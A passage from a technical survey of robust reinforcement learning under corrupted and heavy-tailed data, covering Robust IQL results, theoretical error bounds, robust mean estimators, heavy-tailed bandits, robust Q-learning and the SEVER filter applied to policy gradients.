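Robust IQL also outperformed IQL in harder tests. With noise twice as large, Robust IQL averaged 71.6 across the walker and the hopper under random corruption, compared with 46.6 for IQL. Under adversarial corruption, the averages were 46.6 for Robust IQL and 20.8 for IQL. But no method scored well on the walker when the actions were adversarially corrupted at that scale, and Robust IQL scored only 7.9. In AntMaze, a set of mazes that give a reward only at the goal, Robust IQL averaged 34.5 and IQL 19.4 with 20% of the records corrupted.

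These tests favour Robust IQL in several ways. Yang and colleagues searched over 24 combinations of K, α and δ and list separate choices for each robot and attack, but kept IQL's two main settings fixed. Someone with a corrupted dataset usually doesn't know how it was corrupted and cannot test 24 policies in a clean environment.

The Huber loss's main drawback, that it can undervalue rare outcomes, also doesn't arise in these simulators, because the same action in the same state always has the same result and so the correct targets hardly vary. It would arise with a log of customers' purchases, where the same action can have different results, some of them rare.

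The false next states may be easier to repair than a learning algorithm's scores suggest. Yang and colleagues corrupted states and next states independently, so the record after a false next state usually still holds the true state. If the log preserves the order of the records, a program could find most of these errors by comparing each next state with the state in the following record. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not consider logs that store each state only once, and argue that errors can also arise after a program has split the log into separate records.

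Independent evidence is limited. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 robust methods, but it tests them against changes in the environment after training and does not include Robust IQL.

### What the theory covers

Yang and colleagues bound how much worse IQL's policy becomes when the data are corrupted. Besides ordinary imitation errors, which shrink as the dataset grows, the bound contains the term

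(2R/(1 − γ)²) √(Mζ/N).

Here R is the largest possible reward and N is the number of records. M describes how well the data cover the policy that IQL imitates. No pair of state and action may be more than M times as common under that policy as in the data. The total corruption, ζ, is the sum of the sizes of the errors in all records, with errors in rewards counted twice.

The paper concludes that the effect of corruption disappears in large datasets, provided that ζ grows more slowly than N. This condition holds if, for example, the number of bad records stays at a thousand as the log grows. If a constant share of the records is wrong, as in all the experiments, ζ grows in proportion to N and the corruption term does not shrink.

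The constants are also very large. With R = 1, M = 1 and γ = 0.99, the term is 20,000 √(ζ/N), but no policy can be more than 100 worse than another if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound is therefore informative only if fewer than one record in 80,000 has a reward that is wrong by 1. The theorem also assumes that the learner has already found the optimal value function, so it covers only the imitation step, not value learning, which false next states disrupt.

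A separate lemma supports the Huber loss. It assumes that the noise in the targets has mean zero for every state and action and a finite moment of order 1 + ν. Since ν may be below 1, the variance may be infinite. Under these assumptions, the error of the estimated Q-values shrinks like N^(−ν/(1+ν)) for ν up to 1, which is the usual 1/√N when ν = 1 and N^(−1/3) when ν = 0.5.

Real corruption does not have to average zero. The cart's faulty sensor lowers the average reward in room 3 from 10 to −0.1, which violates the assumption. Calling −0.1 the true average would satisfy it, but the lemma would then guarantee that the estimate converges to −0.1, the wrong value. The adversarial attack on next states also violates the assumption, because it is designed to find states with low values.

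The lemma also requires a suitable threshold δ, which has to grow with the dataset to remove the bias from skewed noise. As δ grows, extreme records gradually regain their influence. In the experiments δ was never above 3. The lemma therefore describes how to recover the average of noisy but uncorrupted data, while the experiments test whether the learner can ignore corrupted data.

### Rarely seen actions

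Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove a limit that applies to every offline method in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*. When an adversary controls a fraction ε of the records, there are one-step problems with S states and A actions in which any learner loses at least about SAε/2 with probability at least 1/4. In problems with several steps, this minimum loss grows in proportion to the number of steps.

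The log covers SA state-action pairs, so at least one pair has no more than 1/(SA) of the records. The adversary concentrates all its corruption on that pair. With 10 states and 5 actions, the rarest pair has at most 2% of the data, so an adversary who controls 1% of all records can falsify at least half of that pair's records, which is enough to break down the median.

Suppose every reward is 0 or 1, and the log shows an average reward of 0.75 for the rare action and 0.5 for a common alternative. If the log is correct, the rare action is better by 0.25. But the adversary may have changed half of the rare action's records from 0 to 1, in which case its true average is 0.25 and it is worse by 0.25. Both cases produce the same log, so the learner must lose 0.25 in one of them. This loss equals SAε/2 = 50 × 0.01/2.

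More data would not help. The adversary needs to change only rewards, and it doesn't have to see the records if it knows how often each state-action pair occurs. Even a learner that could choose these frequencies in advance could do no better than spread the data evenly. Estimating a single mean is easier because all the good records help estimate the same number. Here the learner has SA means to estimate, and the adversary can choose which one to corrupt.

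The harm an attack can do depends on how well the data cover the state-action pairs. Zhang and colleagues consider linear problems, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. They measure uniform coverage by ξ, the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. They run value iteration with a robust regression at each step, and in a large dataset the loss is at most proportional to ε/ξ. When every pair has its own feature, ξ is the rarest pair's share of the data, and ε/ξ is the largest fraction of that pair's records that the adversary can corrupt. If ε exceeds ξ, the adversary can replace all of those records, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

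Most logs do not cover every action, so Zhang and colleagues subtract a penalty from each action's value, with a larger penalty for actions that have less data. The learner can then compete with any policy whose typical states and actions the log covers well. If these states and actions are at most κ times as common under that policy as in the log, the loss grows with √(κε), multiplied by factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

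This method needs to know ε, or at least an upper bound on it. For example, a log of a million records might contain 10,000 for one action, all with a reward of 1, and the rest for a second action with an average reward of 0.5. If the log is clean, the first action is clearly better. If up to 1% of the records may be false, all 10,000 could be fabricated and the first action could be worthless. A learner that always finds the best action in clean data must choose the first action, so it loses 0.5 if that action is in fact worthless. An online agent could check by trying the first action a few more times.

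The experiments with Robust IQL did not test this kind of attack. Even in the adversarial version, the 30% of records to be corrupted were picked at random and only the changes to them were optimised, so most of the good evidence about each part of the task survived. An adversary who corrupted far fewer records could do more harm by targeting an action that rarely appears in the log, and neither a Huber loss nor a quantile of Q-functions could restore the missing evidence.

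Later theory has improved the rates, but they still depend on coverage. For linear problems, *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) obtains a corruption term of order dζ/N, where ζ is again the total corruption. This term nearly matches a lower bound and shrinks faster than the √(ζ/N) term for IQL when there is little corruption. For methods that first learn a model of the environment, *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) derives a lower bound equal to the share of corruption divided by a measure of coverage.

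Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026) reduce the dependence on the number of features in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*. They assume that only s of the d features matter, without knowing which. If the log covers one good policy, their bound on the loss is of order √(κsε), compared with √(κdε) in earlier work. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, the new bound is about 32 times smaller. This does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' lower bound, because that bound applies to a case where every state-action pair has its own feature and all the features matter.

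Zhang and colleagues' penalty does not work well with sparsity. It must hold for every state and action, and since the relevant features are unknown, it has to allow for the worst possible choice of them each time. Tran and colleagues instead evaluate one policy at a time and need a cautious estimate only of its total value from the starting state. In their method, the regression that gives a factor of √ε is impractically slow, while a faster one gives ε^(1/4). At ε = 1%, these factors are 0.10 and 0.32. Even with the faster regression, one step of the algorithm has no known efficient solution.

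### Later methods

*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Xu and Chen, 2025) changes the optimiser rather than the loss. At each update, sharpness-aware minimisation moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that increases the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. This favours solutions whose loss stays low when the parameters change slightly. Xu and Chen use this optimiser only for the network that learns V.

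They tested false states, and mixtures of false states, actions and rewards, on the same three robots with three random seeds. The table gives the average scores.

| Method | Random corruption | Adversarial corruption |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 34.5 | 22.5 |
| IQL, sharpness-aware | 44.4 | 36.0 |
| Robust IQL | 34.0 | 38.2 |
| Robust IQL, sharpness-aware | 39.5 | 40.1 |

The new optimiser improved IQL in all 12 settings but made Robust IQL worse in four. Under random corruption, Robust IQL was no better than IQL, and IQL with the new optimiser did best. These tests did not include false next states, where Robust IQL has its largest advantage. The results suggest that a user who expects mainly bad sensor readings should try the optimiser before the Huber loss.

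Sequence models don't use Bellman targets. A Decision Transformer predicts the next action from the preceding states and actions and the return the agent is meant to achieve, so a false value cannot spread from target to target. It can also use the history to make up for a bad reading. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it beat Robust IQL on all three robots when states were randomly corrupted, scoring 54.5 to 28.4 on the walker. But averaged over all kinds of random corruption, it scored 46.0 to Robust IQL's 60.0, and each pass through the data took about three times as long.

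*Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) adds three protections to this model. The method randomly drops parts of the internal representation during training, gives less weight to records that the model predicts badly, and gradually replaces suspicious values in the dataset with the model's own predictions. The second resembles a redescending loss. The third works for actions and rewards but not as well for states, which have too many dimensions to correct easily.

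*ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repairs the states with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. The researchers first checked whether deleting every corrupted record would be enough, which they could do in an experiment because they knew which records they had changed. IQL, Robust IQL and the other methods did not fully recover, especially when only a tenth of the data was available. Sequence models failed when records were missing from the middle of an episode.

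The method has three stages. First, it adds enough noise to every record that clean and corrupted ones look nearly alike, then trains a diffusion model on short sequences of these noisy records. Second, it uses this model to estimate how much noise each original record contains and marks those with high estimates as corrupted. Third, it trains a second model on the remaining records and uses it to repair the marked ones. Any offline method can then use the repaired dataset.

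Liu and colleagues report that the repair improved every method they tried, including Robust IQL, and brought scores close to those on clean data. For methods based on Bellman targets, it worked about as well as deleting exactly the corrupted records. The theory treats the corruption as added Gaussian noise, so it describes faulty sensors better than poisoning with plausible records.

An agent that can collect new data after offline training can do better still, but it can also get worse. In *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained agents on logs with 30% corruption, then trained them further on new episodes, half of which were corrupted as the program stored them. Robust IQL's average score fell from 58.4 before the further training to 54.9 after it.

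According to He and colleagues, the policy causes the decline. Robust IQL makes the Q-targets less heavy-tailed, but its policy has heavier tails than IQL's, which leaves many poor actions with a small chance of being chosen. This hardly matters in offline tests, where the agent always takes its most probable action, but an agent that explores by sampling from the policy will sometimes try the poor actions.

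Their remedy builds on policy expansion, which freezes the offline policy and trains a second one beside it. Each policy proposes an action, and the agent usually picks the one with the higher Q-value. He and colleagues add a term proportional to (Q − V)/π(a|s), which makes the agent avoid actions that are both worse than average and improbable under the policy that proposed them. They cap the term much more tightly when it is positive, so that an overestimated Q-value cannot dominate the choice.

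Ordinary policy expansion raised the average to 66.6, and the modified version raised it to 75.2. False states remained the hardest case. Even with the modified version, the hopper's score fell from 78.3 to 73.1 during practice, and the walker's fell from 32.2 to 30.5.

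## What can be proved when rewards are heavy-tailed or corrupted?

A proof can cover every reward distribution or attack of a given kind, whereas experiments like those with Robust IQL cover only particular robots and kinds of false records. So far, however, such proofs exist only for much simpler problems. Most of them depend on estimating an average reward accurately from records that are heavy-tailed, corrupted or both. The median and the Huber loss with a fixed threshold are not accurate enough because they are biased when the correct rewards are skewed. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) surveys three estimators that avoid this bias: the trimmed mean, median-of-means and Catoni's estimator.

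### Estimating a mean from heavy-tailed data

Suppose a reward is 1,000 with probability one in a million and otherwise 0. Its true mean is 0.001 and its standard deviation is 1. A sample of 1,000 records has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing the large reward, in which case the sample mean is 1. The general bound on the sample mean's error, σ√(1000/n), is also 1 here, so it cannot be much improved.

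A trimmed mean limits the damage with a cutoff. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, analyse a version that replaces values beyond the cutoff with 0. Their cutoff rises with each new record, but the argument is easier to follow with a single cutoff B. Let u be an upper bound on the average squared reward. The values beyond B contribute at most u/B to the mean, because |x| is less than x²/B whenever |x| exceeds B. This is the largest bias that the cutoff can cause. The remaining values lie between −B and B, so a standard inequality for bounded variables limits their random error to

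√(2uL/n) + BL/(3n),

where n is the number of records and L is the natural logarithm of 1/p, for a failure chance p. A low cutoff increases the bias and a high one increases the random error. With B = √(un/L), both are of order √(uL/n). For 1,000 records, u = 1 and p = 0.001, the cutoff is 12 and the total error is at most 0.23.

Median-of-means divides the records into k blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. If each record has standard deviation σ, the average of a block of N records has standard deviation σ/√N. By Chebyshev's inequality, it then has at most a 1/4 chance of missing the true mean by more than 2σ/√N. The median can be that far off only if at least half of the blocks are, and since the blocks are independent, the chance of this is at most e^(−k/8). With 56 blocks, that chance is below one in a thousand. Dividing 1,000 records this way gives blocks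 of 17, so the error is at most 0.49σ except with that small probability.

Catoni's estimator is an M-estimator whose estimate T solves Σψ(α(xᵢ − T)) = 0. Its score ψ(x) increases with x and lies between −log(1 − x + x²/2) and log(1 + x + x²/2). Both bounds are close to x near zero, so records close to T count about as much as they do in the mean. The influence of a distant record grows at most roughly logarithmically with its distance from T.

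Tight error bounds normally come from averaging exponentials of the data, and these averages can be infinite when the tails are heavy. The logarithm in ψ avoids this problem because the exponential of ψ(x) is at most 1 + x + x²/2, whose average depends only on the mean and the variance. Apart from smaller terms, the error is then at most ασ²/2 + L/(nα). Choosing α = √(2L/(nσ²)) makes these two terms equal, and their sum is σ√(2L/n), the usual bound for the mean of normally distributed data.

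The table compares the estimators for 1,000 records. Each bound fails in a given direction with a probability of at most 0.001.

| Estimator | Error bound | Needed to compute it | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00σ | nothing | a running total |
| Trimmed mean | 0.23√u | a bound on the average squared reward | a running total |
| Median-of-means | 0.49σ | nothing about the variance | one number per block |
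| Catoni | 0.17σ | a bound on the variance | every record |

The trimmed mean in the table depends awkwardly on where zero lies. If every reward rises by 1,000, the variance stays the same, but u grows to about a million and the error bound grows a thousandfold. The other two estimators simply shift by 1,000.

All three estimators allow more extreme values to count as the data accumulate. Catoni's score departs noticeably from a straight line at a distance of about 1/α, which is 8.5σ for 1,000 records and 27σ for 10,000, while the usual Huber threshold stays at 1.345σ. For example, if the cart's collisions are real and happen on 1% of trips, the Huber estimate stays near 10 however large the log is. Median-of-means with 10,000 records in 50 blocks of 200 usually gives the correct answer, because a typical block contains two collisions and so averages (198 × 10 − 2 × 1,000)/200 = −0.1.

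Catoni's method requires a bound on the variance, which is hard to obtain when the tails are heavy. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning Free Catoni Type Joint Robust Estimation*, estimate the mean and variance together from two linked equations. They achieve the same order of error as a method that is given the variance, but assume a finite moment of order slightly above two.

### Bandits with heavy-tailed rewards

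In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses from the same set of actions. Its regret after T rounds is the expected reward lost by not always choosing the best one. Upper-confidence-bound algorithms estimate each action's reward, add a margin of error and choose the action with the highest total. Actions tried only a few times have wide margins, so the agent keeps trying them until its estimates are precise enough.

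Bubeck and colleagues put each of the three estimators into such an algorithm. The chance that a margin fails has to shrink over time, to 1/t² in round t. If the agent has tried an action 100 times by round 1,000, the plain mean gives a margin of σ√(1,000²/100) = 100σ, which is too wide to be useful, while Catoni's estimator gives 0.74σ.

If both margins hold, the agent chooses an inferior action only until it has tried that action a number of times proportional to σ² log(T)/Δ², where Δ is the gap between this action's mean reward and the best one. Each try adds Δ to the regret, so the regret from this action is proportional to σ² log(T)/Δ. Bubeck and colleagues point out that even bounded rewards do not in general allow a better rate, so heavy tails with a finite variance increase the regret by at most a constant factor.

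Infinite variance makes the problem harder. If the rewards have a finite moment of order 1 + ν, with ν between 0 and 1, the factor 1/Δ becomes 1/Δ^(1/ν). For a gap Δ of 0.1 and ν = 0.5, this is 100 instead of 10. Bubeck and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the increase. In their construction, with these numbers, the better action gives a reward of 25 with probability 0.8% and the worse one with probability 0.4%, so the agent needs hundreds of tries to see even a few of these rewards.

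In a linear bandit, each action has d features and its expected reward is a linear function of them. Researchers extended the theory to linear bandits with several methods, including Huber regression with a threshold that changes from round to round. In 2023, Huang and colleagues also applied Huber regression to linear Markov decision processes, where actions affect later states as well as rewards.

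For linear bandits, the best regret bound used to be of order d T^(1/(1+ν)), and several papers described it as optimal. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Tajdini, Scarlett and Jamieson, 2025) finds that those papers had misread an earlier lower bound, which applied to rewards whose moments grow with d, making the problem artificially hard. For a fixed set of actions, the paper's algorithm, which eliminates actions in phases, reduces the factor d to d^((1+3ν)/(2(1+ν))). The paper also proves that this factor must be at least of order d^(2ν/(1+ν)). With 100 features (d = 100) and ν = 0.5, the factor falls from 100 to 46, and the lower bound is 22. The two bounds meet when the variance is finite (ν = 1).

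*Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies problems with finitely many states in which an opponent may change the rewards between episodes. The algorithm skips extreme values and corrects for the resulting bias. Its regret is of order T^(1/(1+ν)) + √T against the opponent and log²(T) if the rewards come from fixed distributions, and it needs no advance information about which case applies. The opponent's rewards are real and count towards the regret, so the task differs from ignoring false records.

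The regret rates in the table hold for any gaps between actions. They omit logarithmic factors and, in the last row, factors for the number of states, actions and steps.

| Problem | Source | Finite variance | ν = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K separate actions | Bubeck and colleagues | √(KT) | K^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
| Linear bandit | Tajdini and colleagues | d√T | d^(5/6) T^(2/3) |
| Markov decision process | Chen and colleagues | √T | T^(2/3) |

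In every row the regret per round tends to zero, because more data eventually reveal the true means.

### Why corruption leaves an error of σ√ε

More data does not have this effect when a constant share of the records is false. The cart's collisions lower the average reward in room 3 by 10.1, and the standard deviation of the reward is about 100. If collisions make up no more than 1% of the log, an adversary who can change 1% of the records can replace every −1,000 with a 10, which makes the log identical to one from a safe corridor.

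A value of σ/√ε that occurs with probability ε contributes about σ² to the variance and ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε to the mean. An adversary who controls a fraction ε of the records can erase every occurrence of it. A learner given only the variance cannot distinguish a value that was erased from one that never occurred, so in one of the two cases its estimate of the mean is off by at least σ√ε/2.

Under Huber contamination, the adversary cannot choose which records to erase, but it can achieve the same effect by adding false ones. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, construct two problems with one state and one action each. With σ = 100 and ε = 1%, the reward in the first problem is 1,000 with probability 0.2525% and otherwise 0. In the second, the rare reward is −1,000. The true means are about 2.5 and −2.5. In each problem, the adversary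 adds more of the missing extreme value than of the other, until both logs contain 0.5% of each and 99% zeros, so no amount of data can distinguish the two problems.

The error in the value is 1/(1 − γ) times the error in the reward, as with any constant reward bias. With γ = 0.99, the true values are about 250 and −250. Maity and Mitra prove that for any learner there is a problem on which its value estimate is wrong by at least a constant times σ√ε/(1 − γ), with probability at least 1/4.

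Robust estimators come within a constant factor of this limit. For median-of-means, this follows from how large the blocks can be. A false record can spoil a whole block, so most blocks stay clean only if each holds fewer than about 1/(2ε) records, or 50 when ε is 1%. The standard deviation of a block's average is then at least σ√(2ε), however many blocks there are.

A trimmed mean that takes its cutoffs from the data achieves the same order of error. The learner splits the records into two halves, uses the first half to find a low and a high quantile, clips the second half to the range between them and averages the result. Its error is at most a constant times σ(√ε + √(ln(8/p)/n)). With ε = 1% and p = 0.001, the two terms are equal at about 900 records, and collecting more data beyond that brings little improvement.

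The limit is lower if we know more about the correct rewards. Suppose they always lie in a known range of width R. If the learner clips every record to this range, each false record moves the average of n records by at most R/n, so the error from corruption is about εR. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, because changing a fraction ε of the rewards from one end of the range to the other shifts the mean by εR.

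A known range helps only if it is narrow. For a range from 0 to 10 and ε = 1%, the error is 0.1. If the range must include collisions at −1,000, the error rises to 10.1, about the same as σ√ε. For normally distributed rewards, 1% contamination can shift the median by only 0.013σ, whereas σ√ε is 0.1σ, because a normal distribution contains no rare extreme values for an adversary to hide or imitate.

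The limit disappears if the correct reward for a given state and action never varies. Maity and Mitra note that the median then recovers this reward exactly if most of the records are correct. The simulators used to test Robust IQL have fixed rewards like this.

### Robust Q-learning

Q-learning updates a table that holds a value Q(s, a) for each state-action pair. The usual update moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards the latest Bellman target, so a single false reward can change the value by any amount.

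In *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024), Maity and Mitra proved near-optimal guarantees for a learner that observes every state-action pair at every step. The 2025 paper covers the more realistic case where the agent visits one pair at a time. The learner stores all past rewards for each pair and, at each visit, uses their trimmed mean in place of the latest reward. Trimming can occasionally fail, so the learner replaces any estimate outside a plausible range with 0. The paper also gives a version that does not require knowing the size or variance of the rewards, and it extends the results to data from one continuous run, where successive states depend on each other.

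Corruption adds a term of order σ√ε/(λ(1 − γ)) to the 2025 error bound, where λ is the share of visits that go to the least-visited state-action pair. With 4,000 pairs, λ is at most 1/4,000, so the bound is at least 4,000 times the lower bound. Part of this gap may come from the proof rather than the algorithm, because the proof allows for an error in every pair at every step, although a pair's value changes only when the agent visits it.

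*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) removes the factor λ and also allows false next states. The learner divides its experience into batches and keeps the table fixed during each one. For every state-action pair, it collects the observed rewards and the current value of the best action in each observed next state. At the end of the batch, it computes the trimmed mean of the rewards and clips it to a plausible range. It then averages the next-state values, clipped to a known range, multiplies the result by γ and adds it to the reward estimate. Each table entry moves halfway towards this sum. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the total number of steps, so the batches become longer as the data accumulate.

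Each update uses many records, so its random error is small. False rewards add an error of order σ√ε to the targets, and this grows to order σ√ε/(1 − γ) in the values, which matches the lower bound when only the rewards are corrupted.

False next states cause an error in the targets of order ε times the range of the values. That range is proportional to 1/(1 − γ), so the final error is of order ε/(1 − γ)² times the reward scale. With γ = 0.99 and 1% of next states false, this is 100 times the reward scale, as large as the values themselves. The bound is therefore informative only if ε is much smaller than 1 − γ. Maity and Mitra do not prove a matching lower bound for false next states, so a better method may exist.

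Huber contamination corrupts all state-action pairs at about the same rate, so the rare pairs are no longer especially vulnerable. The offline lower bound of SAε/2 assumes an adversary who can direct all its corruption at the rarest pair, and batching does not protect against that.

The guarantee has several other conditions:

- The states and actions must be finite in number, and the learner must visit every pair often enough in each batch. Robots and language models have far too many states for this, and the bounds for policy-gradient methods take a different approach.
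- The learner needs an upper bound on ε, and the guarantee then holds with that bound in place of the true value. It also needs bounds on the mean and the variance of the rewards.
- ε must be small. In a large sample, the published formula clips a share of 12ε at each end, so the lower cutoff stays below the upper one only if ε is under about 4%.
- The 2026 proof assumes that the state at each step is an independent draw. Maity and Mitra expect it to extend to continuous runs, as the 2025 proof did.

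The experiments used a grid world with 100 states, 40 actions and γ = 0.5. False rewards were −1,000,000 or −100,000,000, and false next states were random. Ordinary Q-learning failed badly, while the batch method settled near the correct values. But such extreme rewards are the easiest to trim. An adversary following the lower bound would use values of only σ/√ε, which is about 22 when the variance is 5 and ε is 1%.

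The tests also don't meet the theorem's conditions. For this grid world and a 1% failure chance, the theorem requires batches of about nine million steps, even if the agent visits all state-action pairs equally often. One experiment used batches of 1,000 to 10,000 steps, an average of 0.25 to 2.5 visits per pair. Others had 20% corruption, a level at which the published trimming formula cannot apply. The method therefore seems to work under weaker conditions than the proof requires, at least against crude attacks.

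All these bounds concern the error in the estimated values. The agent still chooses the best action in a state if that action's true value exceeds that of every alternative by more than twice that error.

### A constant share or a fixed budget

In 2018, Thodoris Lykouris and colleagues studied bandits in which the adversary can introduce only a fixed total amount of corruption, instead of corrupting a constant share of the records. Because this total does not grow, its effect disappears as correct records accumulate, as in the bound for IQL.

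Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, combine such a budget with heavy-tailed rewards. In each round the adversary sees the chosen action and the true reward, then adds any amount it likes. The budget C is the sum of the absolute values of these amounts over all T rounds. Leaving out logarithms and taking C to be at least 1, the regret is of order

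d T^(1/(1+ν)) + d T^((1−ν)/(2(1+ν))) C.

With finite variance, the bound becomes d√T + dC. With ν = 0.5 and a million rounds, each unit of corruption adds ten times as much to the bound as it does with finite variance, because the algorithm has to allow for larger true rewards and so cannot limit false ones as strictly.

The algorithm divides each prediction error by a scale and applies the Huber loss to the result. The scale grows with C and with the learner's uncertainty about the action's features, so a record with an unusual combination of features, which would otherwise have the most leverage, gets less weight. An earlier method for both problems required finite variance and refitted its model to all past records in every round. Tani and Futami make a single update per round, and the computation it requires does not grow with time. They also prove guarantees for unknown C.

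With ten features, finite variance and a corruption budget C of 1,000, the bound on regret per round is 0.02 after a million rounds and 0.001 after a hundred million, ignoring constants and logarithms. But if the adversary adds 1 to the reward in 1% of rounds, C is 0.01T, and the bound stays above 0.1 per round however long the agent learns.

The two models also treat the size of an error differently. A single false reward of −1,000,000 uses up a corruption budget of a million and makes the regret bound too large to be useful, even though the Huber loss limits that record's influence on the estimate. In a model based on the share of false records, it counts as one bad record. However, the budget model covers an adversary who waits for a particular action before corrupting the reward, which Huber contamination does not.

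The model in which a constant share of rewards is corrupted fits a sensor that fails on 1% of readings, while the model with a fixed corruption budget fits a burst of fake reviews that the operator soon stops.

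## Can policy gradients be protected by filtering?

Policy-gradient methods do not need the table of values that limits robust Q-learning to small problems. But each update depends on an average gradient, a vector with one coordinate per policy parameter, and robust estimators designed for single numbers work badly on long vectors.

### Why trimming each coordinate fails

The simplest approach is to take the median or trimmed mean of each coordinate separately. Suppose the gradients of the correct records follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, and 1% of the records are false. The median of any one coordinate is then off by at most 0.013. But the same false records can shift every coordinate at once, so with d coordinates the estimated gradient can be off by a distance of 0.013√d. For a policy with 10,000 parameters, the error can reach 1.3, which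 is enough to reverse a true gradient of length 1.

False records don't have to look unusual. Suppose each lies one standard deviation above the true mean in every coordinate. No coordinate is extreme, and the distance from the mean is √10,000 = 100, the same as for a typical correct record, so neither trimming nor deleting distant points removes them. They shift the plain mean by 1.0, while the coordinate-wise median has an error of 1.3, which is worse than no protection. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can also have an error of order ε√d. The Tukey median avoids the factor √d by considering every direction instead of only the coordinate axes, but computing it is NP-hard.

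*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) and a paper by Lai, Rao and Vempala from the same year gave the first efficient estimators that largely avoid this growth with d. The estimators use the fact that false records that shift the mean also increase the variance. If a fraction ε of the records shifts the mean by b in some direction, those records must lie b/ε away on average, so they add at least ε(b/ε)² = b²/ε to the variance in that direction. In the example, b is 1, so the false records add about 100 to a variance that would otherwise be 1. The direction of greatest variance is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which standard software can compute.

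A filter deletes records that lie far out in this direction and then repeats the calculation. Once no direction has an excess variance above 1, the remaining false records can shift the mean by only about √ε, or 0.1, however many parameters there are. The filter doesn't need to find every false record, because errors in random directions largely cancel out. If the correct data have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, the error is of order σ√ε, the same limit as when estimating the mean of a single number. However, the proof needs a sample of order d/ε, which is a million records in this example.

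### The SEVER filter

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, extended the filter to any model that learns by minimising a loss. Their method, SEVER, builds on the faster mean estimator of *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) and has six steps:

1. Fit the model to all the records in the usual way.
2. Compute the gradient of each record's loss at the fitted parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
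3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most.
4. Score each record by the squared component of its gradient in that direction.
5. If the scores are too high on average, draw a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, and delete every record that reaches it.
6. Start again with the remaining records, until step 5 deletes nothing.

The filter chooses its cutoff at random, so that a record's chance of deletion is proportional to its score. While the scores remain too high, false records account for at least half of the total score, so on average the filter deletes at least as many false records as correct ones.

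SEVER can handle the regression where the Huber loss failed, in which five records lay on a line with a slope of 1 until someone typed the last input as 5000 instead of 5. The least-squares line passes within 0.006 of the false point, so a filter that deletes the records with the largest losses would delete correct ones. SEVER instead scores records using their gradients. Each gradient is the residual multiplied by the input, so the false record scores 898 and the others score 1, 16, 81 and 255. SEVER always deletes the false record and has a 28% chance of also deleting the one that scores 255. In either case, the next fit has the correct slope of 1, all the gradients are zero, and the algorithm stops.

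Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that if the correct gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, SEVER usually ends at parameters where the gradient of the true loss is at most of order σ√ε. A small gradient means that a convex loss is close to its minimum, but for a neural network it may mean only that training has stopped at a poor solution.

On a spam-detection task with 5,116 features, when 1% of the emails were false, the error rose from 3% to at most 7.3% with SEVER, and to between 13.4% and 20.5% with simpler defences. When 3% were false, a few attacks raised SEVER's error to as much as 13.5%. The model initially classified some of the false emails correctly, so they had no gradient and a low score, and they stood out only after the filter had removed others. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4%.

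### Filtered Policy Gradient

In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, Zhang and colleagues applied SEVER to reinforcement learning. Their adversary can rewrite a fraction ε of all episodes, so every method risks a loss of at least ε/(2(1 − γ)).

The defence starts from the natural policy gradient, which improves a policy through a series of regressions. In each round the agent runs episodes, fits the observed returns as a linear function of state and action features, and multiplies each action's probability by exp(η × predicted value), where η is the learning rate. It then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the cart's predictions in room 1 are 8.1 for right and 7 for left, a round with η = 1 triples the odds of going right. False records affect the policy only by changing the regression's predictions.

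If the false rewards lie between 0 and 1, each corrupted episode can change the regression only by a limited amount. With enough data, the mean squared error of the predicted values is of order ε. The policy's loss in value grows with the square root of this error, so the plain natural policy gradient loses at most order √ε. This guarantee does not cover unlimited false rewards. Filtered Policy Gradient handles them by replacing least squares with SEVER, which keeps the mean squared error to order √ε, so the policy loses at most order ε^(1/4).

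| Method | False rewards | Order of the loss | Value at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any method | unlimited | ε | 0.01 |
| Natural policy gradient | between 0 and 1 | √ε | 0.10 |
| Filtered Policy Gradient | unlimited | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |

The table omits large factors. Suppose there are two actions, γ is 0.9, values can reach 10 and everything else is chosen favourably. Even then, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for the natural policy gradient is below 10 only if fewer than one episode in 2,000 is corrupt. For Filtered Policy Gradient, the limit is one in 400 million. The theorems are therefore mainly useful for showing that the loss need not grow with the number of features.

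They also depend on strong assumptions:

- The value of every policy is a linear function of known features, and there are only a few actions.
- The true rewards have a mean between 0 and 1 and a bounded variance.
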